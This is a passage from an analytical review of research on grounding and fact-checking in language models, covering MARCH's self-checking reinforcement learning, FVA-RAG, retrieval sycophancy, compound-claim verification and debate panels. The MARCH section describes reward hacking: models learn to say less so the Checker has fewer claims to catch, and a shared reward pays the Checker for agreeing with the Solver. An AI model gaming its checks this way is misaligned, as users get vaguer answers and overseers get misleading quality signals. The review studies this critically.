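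To reduce these accidents, the Checker answers each question several times, and a majority vote decides the number. With three independent attempts, a 5% error rate per attempt would fall to at most 0.7%, and the chance of penalising a correct five-number answer would fall from 23% to under 4%. But the attempts come from the same model reading the same documents, so a passage that the model usually misreads will still produce a wrong majority. Differences in format could also remain after the vote. Both prompts ask for bare numbers, so "1.5 million" might become 1.5 in one list and 1500000 in the other.

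False rejections do less damage in training than they would in a filter on live answers, where each one would withhold a correct answer from a user. Training depends on averages over thousands of answers, and correct answers can still get a higher average reward than wrong ones. However, the errors put answers with many numbers at a disadvantage. With a 5% error rate and no vote, a correct answer with ten numbers gets an average reward of −0.40, compared with −0.10 for one with two numbers.

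### Training the Solver and Checker together

The team trains the model with proximal policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning. This method makes outputs more likely when they receive a higher reward than expected and less likely when they receive a lower one. It also penalises the model for moving too far from its starting point. Each training question supplies two outputs, the Solver's answer and the Checker's replies, and both receive the same reward. The Proposer's questions receive no reward, but the Proposer still changes because all three roles share one set of weights.

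The method's main practical attraction is that it needs no human labels or reference answers. The team trained one version, MARCH-STEM, on 4,721 biomedical questions and another, MARCH-General, on 9,000 questions that require facts from several documents. Many of the supplied documents are irrelevant, including 88% of those in one half of the general set.

Because the reward is shared, the Checker earns it for agreeing with the Solver, whether or not the Checker is right. If the Solver writes 43 metres and the Checker correctly finds 34, both outputs get −1. If the Checker had made the same error, both would have got 0. "Cannot answer" never matches a number, so it also gets −1, even when the documents lack the figure. Hiding the Solver's number from the Checker guards against this, because the two should then agree most often when both read the documents correctly.

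Hiding the answer from the Checker does not help when both roles make the same mistake. Suppose the passage also included the height of the light above the sea, 43 metres. The Solver could mistake this for the height of the tower, and so could the Checker, which is the same model reading the same passage. The numbers would match, and the wrong answer would earn the full reward.

### Earning the reward by saying less

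A model can also avoid penalties by giving the Checker less to check. Li and colleagues call this strategy "less said, less leaked" and found signs of it. The average number of questions per answer fell during training, and fell faster when they trained the Checker as well as the Solver. Taken literally, the reward formula gives 0, the highest possible reward, to any answer that yields no questions.

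To fix this, they told the Proposer to write at least three questions, which kept the number much steadier. This doesn't show whether the answers themselves became vaguer. If the Solver stops giving figures, the Proposer can reach three questions only by repeating itself or asking about trivia. The Proposer prompt in the appendix has no minimum, so it's also unclear whether the models behind the main results trained with one. The paper doesn't report how long the answers were, or how many facts they contained, before and after training.

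This gap matters because the main tests reward a model for making no unsupported claims. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could technically avoid hallucinations by copying the source. FACTS has an eligibility check to catch unhelpful answers, but Li and colleagues mention using only its grounding prompt.

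### Results on grounding

Besides FACTS Grounding, the team used RAGTruth and FaithBench, two collections of sources and model-written responses in which people marked the unsupported statements. The trained model wrote new responses to the sources, and a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, judged whether they were consistent with the evidence.

| Test | Before training | MARCH-STEM | MARCH-General |
|---|---|---|---|
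| RAGTruth: summaries | 71.3% | 86.7% | 92.7% |
| RAGTruth: business descriptions written from data | 48.7% | 72.7% | 72.0% |
| RAGTruth: answers to questions | 63.3% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| FaithBench: summaries | 37.5% | 56.9% | 52.8% |
| *Average of the four rows above* | 55.2% | 74.9% | 75.2% |
| FACTS Grounding | 57.1% | 85.2% | 80.1% |

Every score rose by at least 15 points, so a real improvement is likely. Its size is harder to establish, partly because the paper gives two values for one of the baselines. The untrained model scores 48.7% on business descriptions in the main results but 28.7% in the ablations. Each table's average uses that table's own value, so the discrepancy isn't a misprint in a single cell. With the lower value, the four-test average before training would be 50.2%.

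The scores for other models in the same comparison come from Vectara's *FaithJudge Hallucinations Benchmark* (2025), a public leaderboard. For the untrained Llama model, only the 48.7% score matches the leaderboard, which lists 87.3% on summaries, 87.8% on questions and 55.6% on FaithBench, with an overall average of 69.8%. Against that average, MARCH's gain would be about 5 points instead of 20, nearly all of it from the business descriptions.

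The most likely explanation is that the team ran the untrained model on three of the tests and took the fourth score from the leaderboard. If so, the fairest baseline is 50.2%, because the same judge scored the model before and after training, and the gain is about 25 points. The comparison with other models is then weaker evidence, because a different judge scored them. On the leaderboard, the untrained Llama model's average across the same four tests is already level with that of OpenAI's o4-mini at its low setting (70.1%). Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tops the leaderboard but is absent from MARCH's comparison, averages 92.1%.

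The leaderboard's judge, o3-mini, assesses each summary after receiving other summaries of the same article on which people have marked the hallucinations. When Tamber and colleagues tested it on FaithBench, it wrongly rejected 13.3% of consistent summaries and accepted 18.7% of those with clear hallucinations, a balanced accuracy of 84%. Adding three other models and taking a majority vote lowered the balanced accuracy to 80%. Li and colleagues give no error rates for Qwen3-235B.

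Their scoring method can also exaggerate differences between models. The model answers each question eight times, and the majority of the judge's verdicts decides the result. Suppose a model has the same chance of a grounded answer on every question, and a pass takes at least five acceptances. A 70% chance per answer would then produce a score of 81%, and a 40% chance would produce 17%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so the effect is smaller in practice, but the scores still don't show how often a single answer is grounded.

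The team also saved the model every 20 training steps and reported the version with the highest average score on the evaluation benchmarks themselves. This somewhat favours the trained model, because part of that version's lead may be luck.

In the paper's chart, MARCH-STEM scores 85.2% on FACTS Grounding, above GPT-4o (79.2%) and just below Gemini 2.5 Flash (86.6%). The GPT-4o and Gemini scores are averages over the three original FACTS judges, so the ranking is only approximate.

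### What training the Checker adds

In some runs, the team updated the model only on the Solver's answers. The Checker still did the checking, but its replies earned no reward. The RAGTruth column below is the mean of its three tests. The last column is the mean accuracy on three sets of questions that require several facts, with 500 questions from each.

| Training data | Roles rewarded | RAGTruth | FACTS Grounding | Multi-step questions |
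|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 54.4% | 57.1% | 19.3% |
| General | Solver | 79.4% | 80.1% | 31.6% |
| General | Solver and Checker | 79.6% | 76.6% | 37.8% |
| STEM | Solver | 70.8% | 77.1% | 29.2% |
| STEM | Solver and Checker | 74.9% | 81.5% | 35.7% |

Most of the improvement in grounding appears without training the Checker. Training it as well lowered the FACTS Grounding score from 80.1% to 76.6% with the general data, and raised it from 77.1% to 81.5% with the STEM data. The percentages are consistent with testing on the 860 public FACTS examples, in which case the drop would be 30 answers and the rise 38. The margin of error for such differences is about 4 points, so the 3.5-point drop could be chance, and the 4.4-point rise is only just outside the margin.

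The paper's summary gives average grounding scores of 79.55% without Checker training and 79.59% with it, but the four scores behind the second figure average 78.84%, so the average was lower with Checker training. In the main results, MARCH-General's FACTS Grounding score of 80.12% is identical to the Solver-only score in the ablations, so it may belong to a model whose Checker received no training. MARCH-STEM's score of 85.23% matches none of the ablation runs.

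The multi-step questions provide better evidence for training both roles. Accuracy rose by about 6 points with either set of training data, and a model can't improve its score by saying less, because the judge compares its answers with reference answers. But training with a general-purpose reward model, which wasn't tuned for checking documents, raised accuracy more than MARCH did, from 19.3% to between 44.7% and 48.7%. Much of the untrained model's weakness on these questions therefore had little to do with document checking. Applying MARCH on top of this training raised accuracy by another 5 points, 1 to 2 of which came from training the Checker. With ten worked examples in the prompt, training the Checker contributed 5 points with the general data and nearly 12 with the STEM data.

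The team also compared the all-or-nothing reward with a penalty proportional to the share of mismatched numbers. With both roles trained on the general data, the all-or-nothing reward averaged 61.3% over seven tests, and the proportional penalty averaged 55.5%. Most of the difference came from the multi-step questions. On FACTS Grounding the two were almost equal, at 76.6% and 77.0% respectively.

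Another comparison suggests that results may vary considerably between runs. Rewarding success with 1 and failure with 0, instead of 0 and −1, lowered the seven-test average from 59.1% to 50.4%. Li and colleagues suggest that successes are rare early in training, so a bonus for success gives too little contrast. But success is worth one point more than failure in both schemes, so the gap must come from technical details, such as how the training method discounts rewards over long outputs, or from chance. If chance can produce a gap of almost 9 points, the 3- and 4-point effects of training the Checker are weak evidence.

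The method also works on a second model, Qwen3-8B. Its FACTS Grounding score rose from 52.4% to about 64% with either set of training data, roughly half the Llama model's gain.

### The Checker's own error rates

The paper gives no false acceptance or false rejection rate for the Checker, in the main text or the appendices. All the results above measure the trained model's answers. A generator can improve under a mediocre Checker if wrong answers lose the reward more often than right ones. Measuring the two rates would require people to label a sample of the Solver's numbers as supported or unsupported.

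The closest the MARCH paper comes to this is testing the trained model as a judge of other models' answers on ContextualJudgeBench. *Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) introduced this benchmark, which contains 2,000 pairs of answers. For each pair, the judge sees a question or instruction, its source text and both answers, and must pick the better one. MARCH training raised the model's average score from 29.7% to about 52%, close to the best models in the MARCH paper's comparison.

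The two MARCH models score only 37.2% and 38.1% on the part labelled "Refusal (Ans.)". Each pair in this part contains a real answer and a refusal to a question that the source text can answer, so the judge should pick the real answer. The low scores therefore don't show that the models refuse to answer most questions, or that the Checker rejects most correct claims. In the companion part, the source text can't answer the question, so the refusal is the right choice. Xu and colleagues report "consistent accuracy", which in tests of this kind usually means that the judge must pick correctly with the two answers in both orders. Random guessing would then score 25%.

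The scores suggest a leaning towards refusals. The untrained model scored 28.0% where the real answer was correct and 43.2% where the refusal was correct. Training raised both figures but raised the second more, to 57.8% for MARCH-General and 64.0% for MARCH-STEM. The largest gain on the benchmark, from 11.4% to 48.1%, was in picking the more concise of two answers. The model may have learned to prefer saying less, though better judgement would also explain the gain.

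Tamber and colleagues tested the same Llama model without MARCH training, which gives a rough idea of how well it checks text. Its balanced accuracy over four datasets averaged 58% to 59% when it judged whole summaries, and 68% when it judged lists of single claims with a different prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 77% on whole summaries to 73% on claims. Splitting an answer into claims may therefore suit a small checker, which supports MARCH's design. These tests covered every kind of claim, and the model could see the text it was checking. Looking up a number is probably easier, so MARCH's Checker may well do better than 68%, but the published results don't show by how much.

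## FVA-RAG and fact-checking by search

MARCH's Checker reads only the documents that come with the question. If those documents repeat a mistake in the question, hiding the answer from the Checker doesn't help. In *FVA-RAG*, Ravishankara (2025) proposes a second search for evidence against the first answer. How much this helps depends on whether a fact-checker's errors come from failing to find evidence or failing to use it.

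### Searches that start from a false premise

If someone asks about the health benefits of eating glass, a typical search ranks passages by similarity to the question, so pages that mention "health benefits", "eating" and "glass" come first, including satire and debunked myths. The model may then treat these pages as support. Ravishankara calls this *retrieval sycophancy*. A verifier that only compares the answer with the retrieved passages will miss the problem, because the answer matches them.

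Ravishankara doesn't measure how often this happens, but two later studies are relevant. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked chatbots with web search about same-day BBC news in February 2026. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, four leading chatbots scored 88–96%. The team then changed one fact in each of 100 questions. One altered question credited a figure of 53% to the Heritage Foundation, while the BBC article credited it to the Center for Progressive Reform. The correct choice was "Insufficient information to answer".

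| Chatbot | Flagged the false premise | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

The marking is strict, since a chatbot that answered "53%" would have given a figure from the article. The scores cover each product as a whole, so they don't show whether errors came from the search or from the model's reading of the results.

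Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, separated the two. They wrote 200 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that no model could answer from memory. A typical question asks who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In one version, the user also suggests a wrong name and asks the model to check it. The model can make up to eight calls to search the collection or open a document. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the wrong suggestion lowered accuracy and how much less often the model found and opened at least one document supporting the right answer.

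| Model | Accuracy lost | Found less often | Opened less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The two GPT models' searches stopped returning the evidence against the user's suggestion, which is the problem FVA-RAG targets. Qwen3-Next usually found that evidence but often did not open it. The last three models in the table mostly opened it but still answered wrongly more often. The search tool matched keywords, so a query containing the suggested name favoured documents with that name. The effect could be smaller with a search that matches meaning.

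### Searching for evidence against the draft

FVA-RAG treats its first answer as a hypothesis to test:

1. It retrieves passages for the question and writes a draft answer.
2. From the question and the draft, a model writes "kill queries", which are searches for negations, retractions and authoritative refutations.
3. A smaller model, trained to detect contradictions, compares the draft with each passage from these searches. If the highest probability of contradiction is at least 0.5, the draft counts as falsified.
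4. The answering model rewrites a falsified draft using both sets of passages. Its instructions tell it to acknowledge that the draft was invalid, to base the correction on the counter-evidence and to answer cautiously if the evidence is thin. A draft that survives step 3 stands.

One test question is whether doctors recommend defibrillation for a cardiac flatline. The draft answer was that defibrillation can restart the heart, a myth familiar from television. The system corrected this using medical guidelines that call for CPR instead.

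Step 3 rejects a draft if any one passage contradicts it, so each extra passage raises the risk of rejecting a correct draft. The contradiction score also doesn't measure how reliable a passage is. A search for evidence against a correct statement about vaccines may return misinformation, which contradicts the statement as clearly as the guidelines contradict the television myth. The rewriting model could notice the misinformation, but it is prompted with the premise that the draft was wrong.

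### The frozen test on TruthfulQA

Ravishankara tested FVA-RAG on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The methods searched saved results instead of the live web so that they all had the same material. There were two collections of saved results, and the second contained more counter-evidence. Each method could make two searches per question and receive three passages per search. GPT-4o wrote the answers and graded them against reference answers.

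The baselines were Self-RAG, in which the model judges whether retrieved passages are relevant and support its answer, and CRAG, which can search again when the first results look poor. Ravishankara imitated both by prompting GPT-4o, so the results don't measure the original systems, which use specially trained models.

| | Standard collection | More counter-evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG accuracy | 71.1% | 72.2% |
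| CRAG accuracy | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| FVA-RAG accuracy | 79.8% | 80.0% |
| FVA-RAG drafts overturned | 200 (24.5%) | 239 (29.3%) |

FVA-RAG's lead over CRAG is too large to be chance. On the standard collection, it was right on 117 questions that CRAG got wrong, and wrong on 48 that CRAG got right. These counts compare the two systems' final answers, so they don't show how often FVA-RAG's verifier changed a correct draft into a wrong answer. The paper doesn't report that number, or how many drafts were correct to begin with. If 583 drafts were correct, matching CRAG's total, FVA-RAG's final total of 652 could reflect 69 corrections and no correct drafts made wrong, or 134 corrections and 65 correct drafts made wrong.

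The test also lacks a baseline in which GPT-4o simply answers, with or without one search. The results by category suggest that part of FVA-RAG's lead may come from the baselines' self-critique making GPT-4o's answers worse. On 21 questions about myths and fairytales, Self-RAG got 10 right and FVA-RAG got 18, but FVA-RAG overturned only five drafts, so at least three of its eight extra right answers must have come from drafts it left alone. On 26 questions about the paranormal, it got eight more right than Self-RAG and overturned six drafts.

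Adding counter-evidence to the collection led FVA-RAG to overturn 39 more drafts but gave it only two more right answers, while CRAG gained 21. The drafts may have changed too, since the first search used the same enlarged collection, but overturning more of them still brought almost no net benefit. The effect may be worse on ordinary questions, where fewer drafts are wrong.

Xiao and Yu tried a simpler version of the idea, without a separate verifier, by telling models to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis before answering. When the user had suggested a wrong name, this instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points and GLM-5's by 30.1. It lowered MiniMax's accuracy by 10.5 points, even though MiniMax opened counter-evidence more often than it did without the instruction. GLM-5 opened counter-evidence only slightly more often, so most of its gain must have come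 from using the evidence better.

### Following the evidence to the verdict

Pavlíček and colleagues followed the evidence for each claim through every stage of a fact-checker to find out where it goes wrong. Their sample had 100 claims from FEVER, 100 from AVeriTeC and 93 from FEVER 2.0, a version with claims written to fool fact-checkers. All three sets include annotations of the evidence people used to reach the correct label.

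The program saved the search results, the packet of up to eight passages sent to the judge, the judge's verdict, and the final verdict after validation rules were applied. The team then looked for the first stage at which the annotated evidence was incomplete. If the judge had received all of that evidence, the error came from the judgement or the rules. The team counted technical failures, such as unusable replies, separately.

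In the first experiment, the checker searched small stores containing little besides the annotated evidence. With a single search per claim, it made 78 errors, 62 of them on claims that had annotated evidence. The search found complete evidence for all 62. The system then dropped part of it for two claims and had a technical failure on four. In the remaining 56 cases, 90% of the 62, the judge had the complete evidence and the final verdict was still wrong. Because the small stores made searching easy, these results don't show how often searches fail in practice.

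The largest group of errors is the 33 claims mentioned earlier that ended as "not enough information" although the complete evidence pointed to a definite label.

| Origin of the verdict | Reason | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Judge abstained | The evidence implied the verdict without stating it | 5 |
| | The judge did not resolve an unusual wording | 2 |
| | The judge did not treat a satirical or fabricated origin as refutation | 4 |
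| | The judge did not take a step of arithmetic or evaluation | 4 |
| Rules overturned the verdict | The verdict field contradicted the judge's reasoning | 5 |
| | The judge marked no passage as fully matching its verdict | 3 |
| | A second review withheld the verdict | 8 |
| | The judge reported a conflict without firm evidence on both sides | 2 |

The saved replies show whether the judge or the rules produced each verdict. The finer reasons are less certain because Claude proposed them and no one validated them independently. Some of the abstentions are defensible. For example, the judge abstained on the claim that *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* is a horror film when the passage described it as science fiction. FEVER labels the claim as refuted, but a film can be both.

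In the five contradictory replies, which include the Labor Day case, the judge reasoned that the claim was refuted but entered "supported", and the validation rule could only change this to "not enough information". Taking the verdict from the judge's assessments of the individual passages would have given the correct label all five times, but this repair doesn't always work. In a separate experiment where ten models judged identical packets, eight of them produced 27 such contradictions in total. The passage assessments pointed to the correct label in 19 of the 27.

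The second review made more verdicts wrong than it corrected. When a claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the cited passages establish who said what and when. The review ran on 15 claims and withheld ten verdicts. Seven of the ten had been correct, one changed from wrong to a correct "not enough information", and two were wrong before and after. The review also ran on the claim "35% of revenue goes to states" because the program treated "states" as a verb.

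Together, the rules changed ten correct verdicts to wrong ones, corrected five wrong verdicts and replaced nine wrong verdicts with other wrong ones. They could correct an error only when the right label was "not enough information", which applied to just seven of the 100 AVeriTeC claims. On that set, the number of correct verdicts fell from 71 to 65. A publisher might accept this loss to have a passage supporting every verdict, but the review also blocked verdicts that did have one.

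### Compound claims

A judge can also accept a false claim because its most prominent part is true. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Verification Fails* with claims about clinical trials, scientific tables and charts. One trial was open only to Japanese women with a certain type of breast cancer and a tumour larger than 2 cm. A false claim about this trial gave the cancer type and tumour size correctly, but added that women could enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background".

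To make such claims, the team started from a true claim and had GPT-5-mini diagram the reasoning behind it. Each diagram has five facts taken directly from the source, three relationships between those facts and three conclusions that combine the relationships. GPT-5-mini then altered one relationship or conclusion and wrote a false claim from it, leaving the five facts unchanged. One team member removed claims that were ambiguous or accidentally true, which left 203 about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts. For comparison, the team used false claims from existing benchmarks. Those claims usually change one obvious element, such as a number.

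All eight commercial models accepted more compound false claims than ordinary ones on all three types of source. The difference ranged from 2 to 27 points and was generally largest on charts. The table gives the chart results for six of the models.

| Model | False rejection | False acceptance: ordinary claims | False acceptance: compound claims | Balanced accuracy with compound claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
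| GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 7.5% | 12.3% | 72% |
| GPT-5-mini | 21.6% | 15.5% | 26.6% | 76% |
| o4-mini | 21.1% | 12.2% | 36.6% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 24.4% | 12.7% | 39.4% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.4% | 5.2% | 16.9% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.3% | 40.8% | 49.3% | 59% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepts far fewer false compound claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash, but it also rejects nearly half of the true ones, and the two have the same balanced accuracy. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off when they varied Gemini's instructions. Telling it to reject anything without explicit support reduced false acceptance but increased false rejection. Telling it to reject only what the source contradicts had the opposite effect. Adding an instruction to split the claim into parts before judging it made the strict rule stricter and the lenient rule more lenient. They conclude that models differ mainly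 in how strict they are, not in how well they reason. That fits Claude and Gemini, but a difference in strictness can't explain why GPT-5-mini makes fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o-mini.

Another experiment gave the models parts of the reasoning diagram along with the source. The five facts alone did not consistently improve accuracy. Adding the relationships between them helped, and adding the conclusions brought accuracy close to its maximum on trials and tables. This suggests that the models had trouble combining facts rather than finding them, although the conclusions nearly give away the answer. The Japanese trial is a weaker example of this problem because a single line of the source refutes the claim, so some of the errors may come from overlooking a condition.

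### Judging passages as a set

Many verifiers score each passage separately and then combine the scores. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) argue in *SURE-RAG* that this can't establish whether the evidence is sufficient, because sufficiency is a property of the whole set of passages. Suppose the claim is that the designer of the Orrin Point lighthouse was born in Bergen. If one passage names the designer and another gives that person's birthplace, the two together support the claim, but neither does alone.

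Common methods of combining scores fail in different ways. Taking the highest support score can lead to accepting the claim when one passage looks convincing but the other is missing. Averaging can hide a clear refutation. If one passage has a refutation score of 0.9 and seven irrelevant ones score 0.05, the mean is only 0.16.

SURE-RAG also scores the passages one at a time, but it passes a summary of all the scores to a small classifier. The summary includes the strongest support and refutation, the disagreement between passages, how much of the answer they cover and how uncertain the search was. The classifier labels the answer supported, refuted or insufficiently supported, and the system gives the answer only if the classifier labels it supported with enough confidence.

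Qiu and colleagues built a test of 4,026 examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Some examples include all the necessary evidence, while others are missing a step, contain only irrelevant passages, or pair the evidence with an altered answer. The results below are F1 scores averaged over the three labels.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Highest score of any passage | 0.59 |
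| Mean score of the passages | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.73 |
| SURE-RAG without search information | 0.84 |
| Trained model that reads all passages together | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.90 |

The results support judging the passages as a set, but the best evidence comes from the model that reads them together. SURE-RAG's search information comes partly from how the team built the test, and without that information SURE-RAG falls well behind the model that reads the passages together. Removing the measures of coverage, disagreement or conflict one at a time left the score almost unchanged or slightly improved it. Because SURE-RAG never compares passages with each other, it also can't check that the designer in one passage is the person born in Bergen in another.

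When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions on which it was most confident, 16% of its answers lacked support, compared with 26% for averaging. This advantage disappeared when it answered 70% of questions. The method also transferred poorly to HaluBench, a set of more natural answers, where it scored an F1 of 0.33 for detecting unsafe answers, against 0.74 for GPT-4o.

### Better judging or better evidence

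In their second experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with 20.8 million Wikipedia passages and, for each AVeriTeC claim, a large collection of archived web pages. Accuracy with a single search fell from 81% to 62% on FEVER, from 74% to 57% on FEVER 2.0 and from 65% to 36% on AVeriTeC. Errors on claims with annotated evidence also shifted to earlier stages.

| First problem found | Small stores | Full stores |
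|---|---|---|
| Evidence not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| Evidence in the store but not found | 0 | 28 |
| Evidence found but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Complete evidence, wrong final verdict | 56 | 20 |
| **Total** | **62** | **90** |

Better judging and validation could directly address about 22% of these errors with the full stores, compared with 90% with the small stores. The 22% is rough because, for AVeriTeC, the team counted evidence as complete if the judge received any passage from every cited page, even if it was the wrong passage. A missing page also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict. The checker still judged 23 of 60 claims correctly when at least one cited page was absent from the store.

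Retrieval was also the main problem in the news test by Suzgun and colleagues, where wrong or missing sources caused over 70% of errors. But searching more doesn't necessarily find better evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues tested an agent that chose its own searches and made eight to eleven model calls per claim instead of about one. Compared with a single search, its accuracy was 4 points higher on FEVER, 5 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC, all within the margin of error. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%. The agent also gave the judge complete evidence less often.

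Using different sources may work better than repeating similar searches. *Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (Gong, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with a database of linked facts and adds web pages when those facts are insufficient. The paper reports balanced accuracy more than 5 points above earlier methods, but the system also changes how the model reasons, so the gain may not come from the evidence alone.

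More evidence can also expose weaknesses in the judge. Of the 65 Wikipedia claims labelled "not enough information", the checker got 49 right with the small stores and only 14 with the full ones. In nearly all the new errors, it gave a definite verdict. The judge may have treated related passages as conclusive, or Wikipedia may contain evidence that the annotators missed. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check which explanation was correct.

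A better judge could therefore correct contradictory verdict fields, notice a false condition in a compound claim and connect facts from separate passages. But neither a better judge nor a panel of judges sharing the same evidence can recover a page that the store lacks or the search missed. In those cases, a judge that doesn't already know the answer can at best recognise the gap and return "not enough evidence", and a grounded verdict of true or false requires better evidence.

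## One model in three reviewing roles

Discussion might help reviewers notice a detail or correct a hasty reading, even when they share the same evidence. Ji (2026) tested this in *More Debate, Same Evidence* with three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat that read the same claim and evidence, then argued over whether the evidence supported the claim.

### The panel and its rules

Each copy has a prompt for a different role:

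- The **skeptic** looks for contradictions, unsupported details and gaps in the evidence.
- The **advocate** accepts paraphrase and direct inference as support, and rejects a claim mainly when the evidence contradicts it or is clearly missing.
- The **domain expert** checks that the evidence covers every name, quantity and relationship in the claim.

In the first round, each role gives a verdict, a confidence score and reasons without seeing the others' work. In the second, each reads the first-round arguments and may change its verdict. A program then goes through these rules in order and stops at the first one that applies:

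1. If a structural check settles the case early, return that verdict.
2. If at least two roles accept the claim, return "supported".
3. If at least two reject it, return "unsupported".
4. If the input can't be judged, say so.
5. If the vote is split and the skeptic rejects the claim, return "unsupported".
6. Otherwise, abstain.

Suppose the claim is that the Orrin Point lighthouse is 43 metres tall. The skeptic rejects it because the passage gives the height as 34 metres, but the advocate and the expert both accept it. Rule 2 returns "supported", and the program never reaches the skeptic's veto in rule 5. When all three roles give a definite verdict, two of them must agree and the majority decides, so the veto can't apply. It serves only as a tie-break when a role abstains, for example if the skeptic rejects the claim, the advocate accepts it and the expert abstains.

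### Six datasets and two different models

Ji used 1,950 examples from six datasets, half supported and half unsupported. "Unsupported" covers contradicted claims and claims without enough evidence. An abstention counts as an error. The panel judged each example in all six possible speaking orders.

| Dataset | What the judge checks | Single judge | Panel | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
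| VitaminC | Wikipedia claims after subtle edits | 76.8% | 85.3% | +8.5 (4.5 to 12.4) |
| Composed | Four Wikipedia claims joined into one | 48.5% | 50.5% | +2.0 (0.8 to 3.5) |
| RAGTruth | Text written from supplied documents | 63.8% | 65.8% | +2.0 (−0.2 to 4.2) |
| HaluEval | Answers to questions | 82.4% | 82.9% | +0.5 (−1.9 to 2.9) |
| WiCE | Wikipedia claims with detailed evidence | 82.8% | 80.9% | −2.0 (−3.9 to 0.0) |
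| SciFact | Scientific claims | 81.3% | 76.9% | −4.4 (−6.9 to −2.0) |

Only the changes on VitaminC, Composed and SciFact are clearly different from zero. The gain on Composed has no practical value, because a judge that rejected everything would score 50%.

The single judge was a different model from the panel, GPT-5 mini, so the changes in the table combine the effect of using a panel with the effect of switching models. Ji calls this the study's largest limitation.

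Ji also compared the panel with a second single judge on three datasets, describing this judge only as a "reasoning" model. It scored 90.9% on VitaminC, and Ji reports that the panel scored 1.3 points lower. The panel's score in the table above is 5.6 points lower. The panel's gain on VitaminC disappears either way, but the mismatch makes the other two comparisons hard to use. On WiCE, Ji reports that the panel scored 2.3 points below the reasoning judge's 73.4%, but the panel's score in the table is 80.9%. The panel's scores in the comparison with the reasoning judge must come from a different run or setting.

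### A moved threshold or better judgement

Ji argues that the debate mostly makes the panel stricter or more lenient, by moving its threshold for accepting a claim. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains how psychologists separate this threshold from *sensitivity*, the ability to tell the two kinds of case apart. The usual measure of sensitivity is:

*d′* = *z*(share of supported claims accepted) − *z*(false acceptance rate)

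Here *z* converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. A judge that guesses has a *d′* of 0, and moving the threshold alone doesn't change *d′*. The distinction between *d′* and the threshold matters because one judge can catch more than another at its default threshold and still be worse at every threshold, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) proves.

Ji reports recall separately for supported and unsupported claims. On VitaminC, for example, the share of supported claims accepted rose from 58.4% to 76.4%. The table below converts the recall figures into error rates and *d′*.

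| Dataset | False rejection, single → panel | False acceptance, single → panel | *d′*, single → panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| VitaminC | 41.6% → 23.6% | 4.8% → 5.8% | 1.88 → 2.29 |
| RAGTruth | 16.3% → 23.1% | 56.1% → 45.3% | 0.83 → 0.85 |
| HaluEval | 15.9% → 13.5% | 19.3% → 20.7% | 1.87 → 1.92 |
| WiCE | 12.5% → 20.5% | 21.9% → 17.7% | 1.93 → 1.75 |
| SciFact | 30.0% → 37.1% | 7.4% → 9.1% | 1.97 → 1.66 |
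| Composed | 99.8% → 96.2% | 3.2% → 2.8% | Not meaningful |

RAGTruth fits Ji's account well, because the panel is stricter than the single judge but no better at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. WiCE shows the same shift with some loss of sensitivity. On SciFact, both error rates rise, which a threshold shift can't explain, though extra abstentions could. On VitaminC, false rejections fall by 18 points while false acceptances rise by only one, so sensitivity improved as well. The newer model alone, rather than the debate, could explain that improvement.

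The second-round arguments give more direct evidence. Ji converted the arguments into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how far each second-round argument was from the first-round material. Across about 61,000 arguments the median distance was 0.068, which is close to repetition and suggests that the typical second-round argument adds little. However, this measure can miss a short but decisive correction, since changing "43 metres" to "34 metres" barely changes an embedding.

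Debate also did not make the roles' confidence a better predictor of correctness. Second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence but only 0.10 with correctness. Verdicts with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9% of the time, compared with only about 58% for those at 0.9 or above.

Ji also reported that 54.3% of changed verdicts ended up correct on RAGTruth, 50.2% on Composed and 29.6% on WiCE. These shares are weak evidence because the counts behind them conflict with the panel's results. On WiCE, 1,923 changes reportedly ended in a wrong verdict, but the panel was wrong in only about 570 of its 3,000 trials. The counts may cover individual roles' verdicts instead of the panel's.

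### The same model with and without roles

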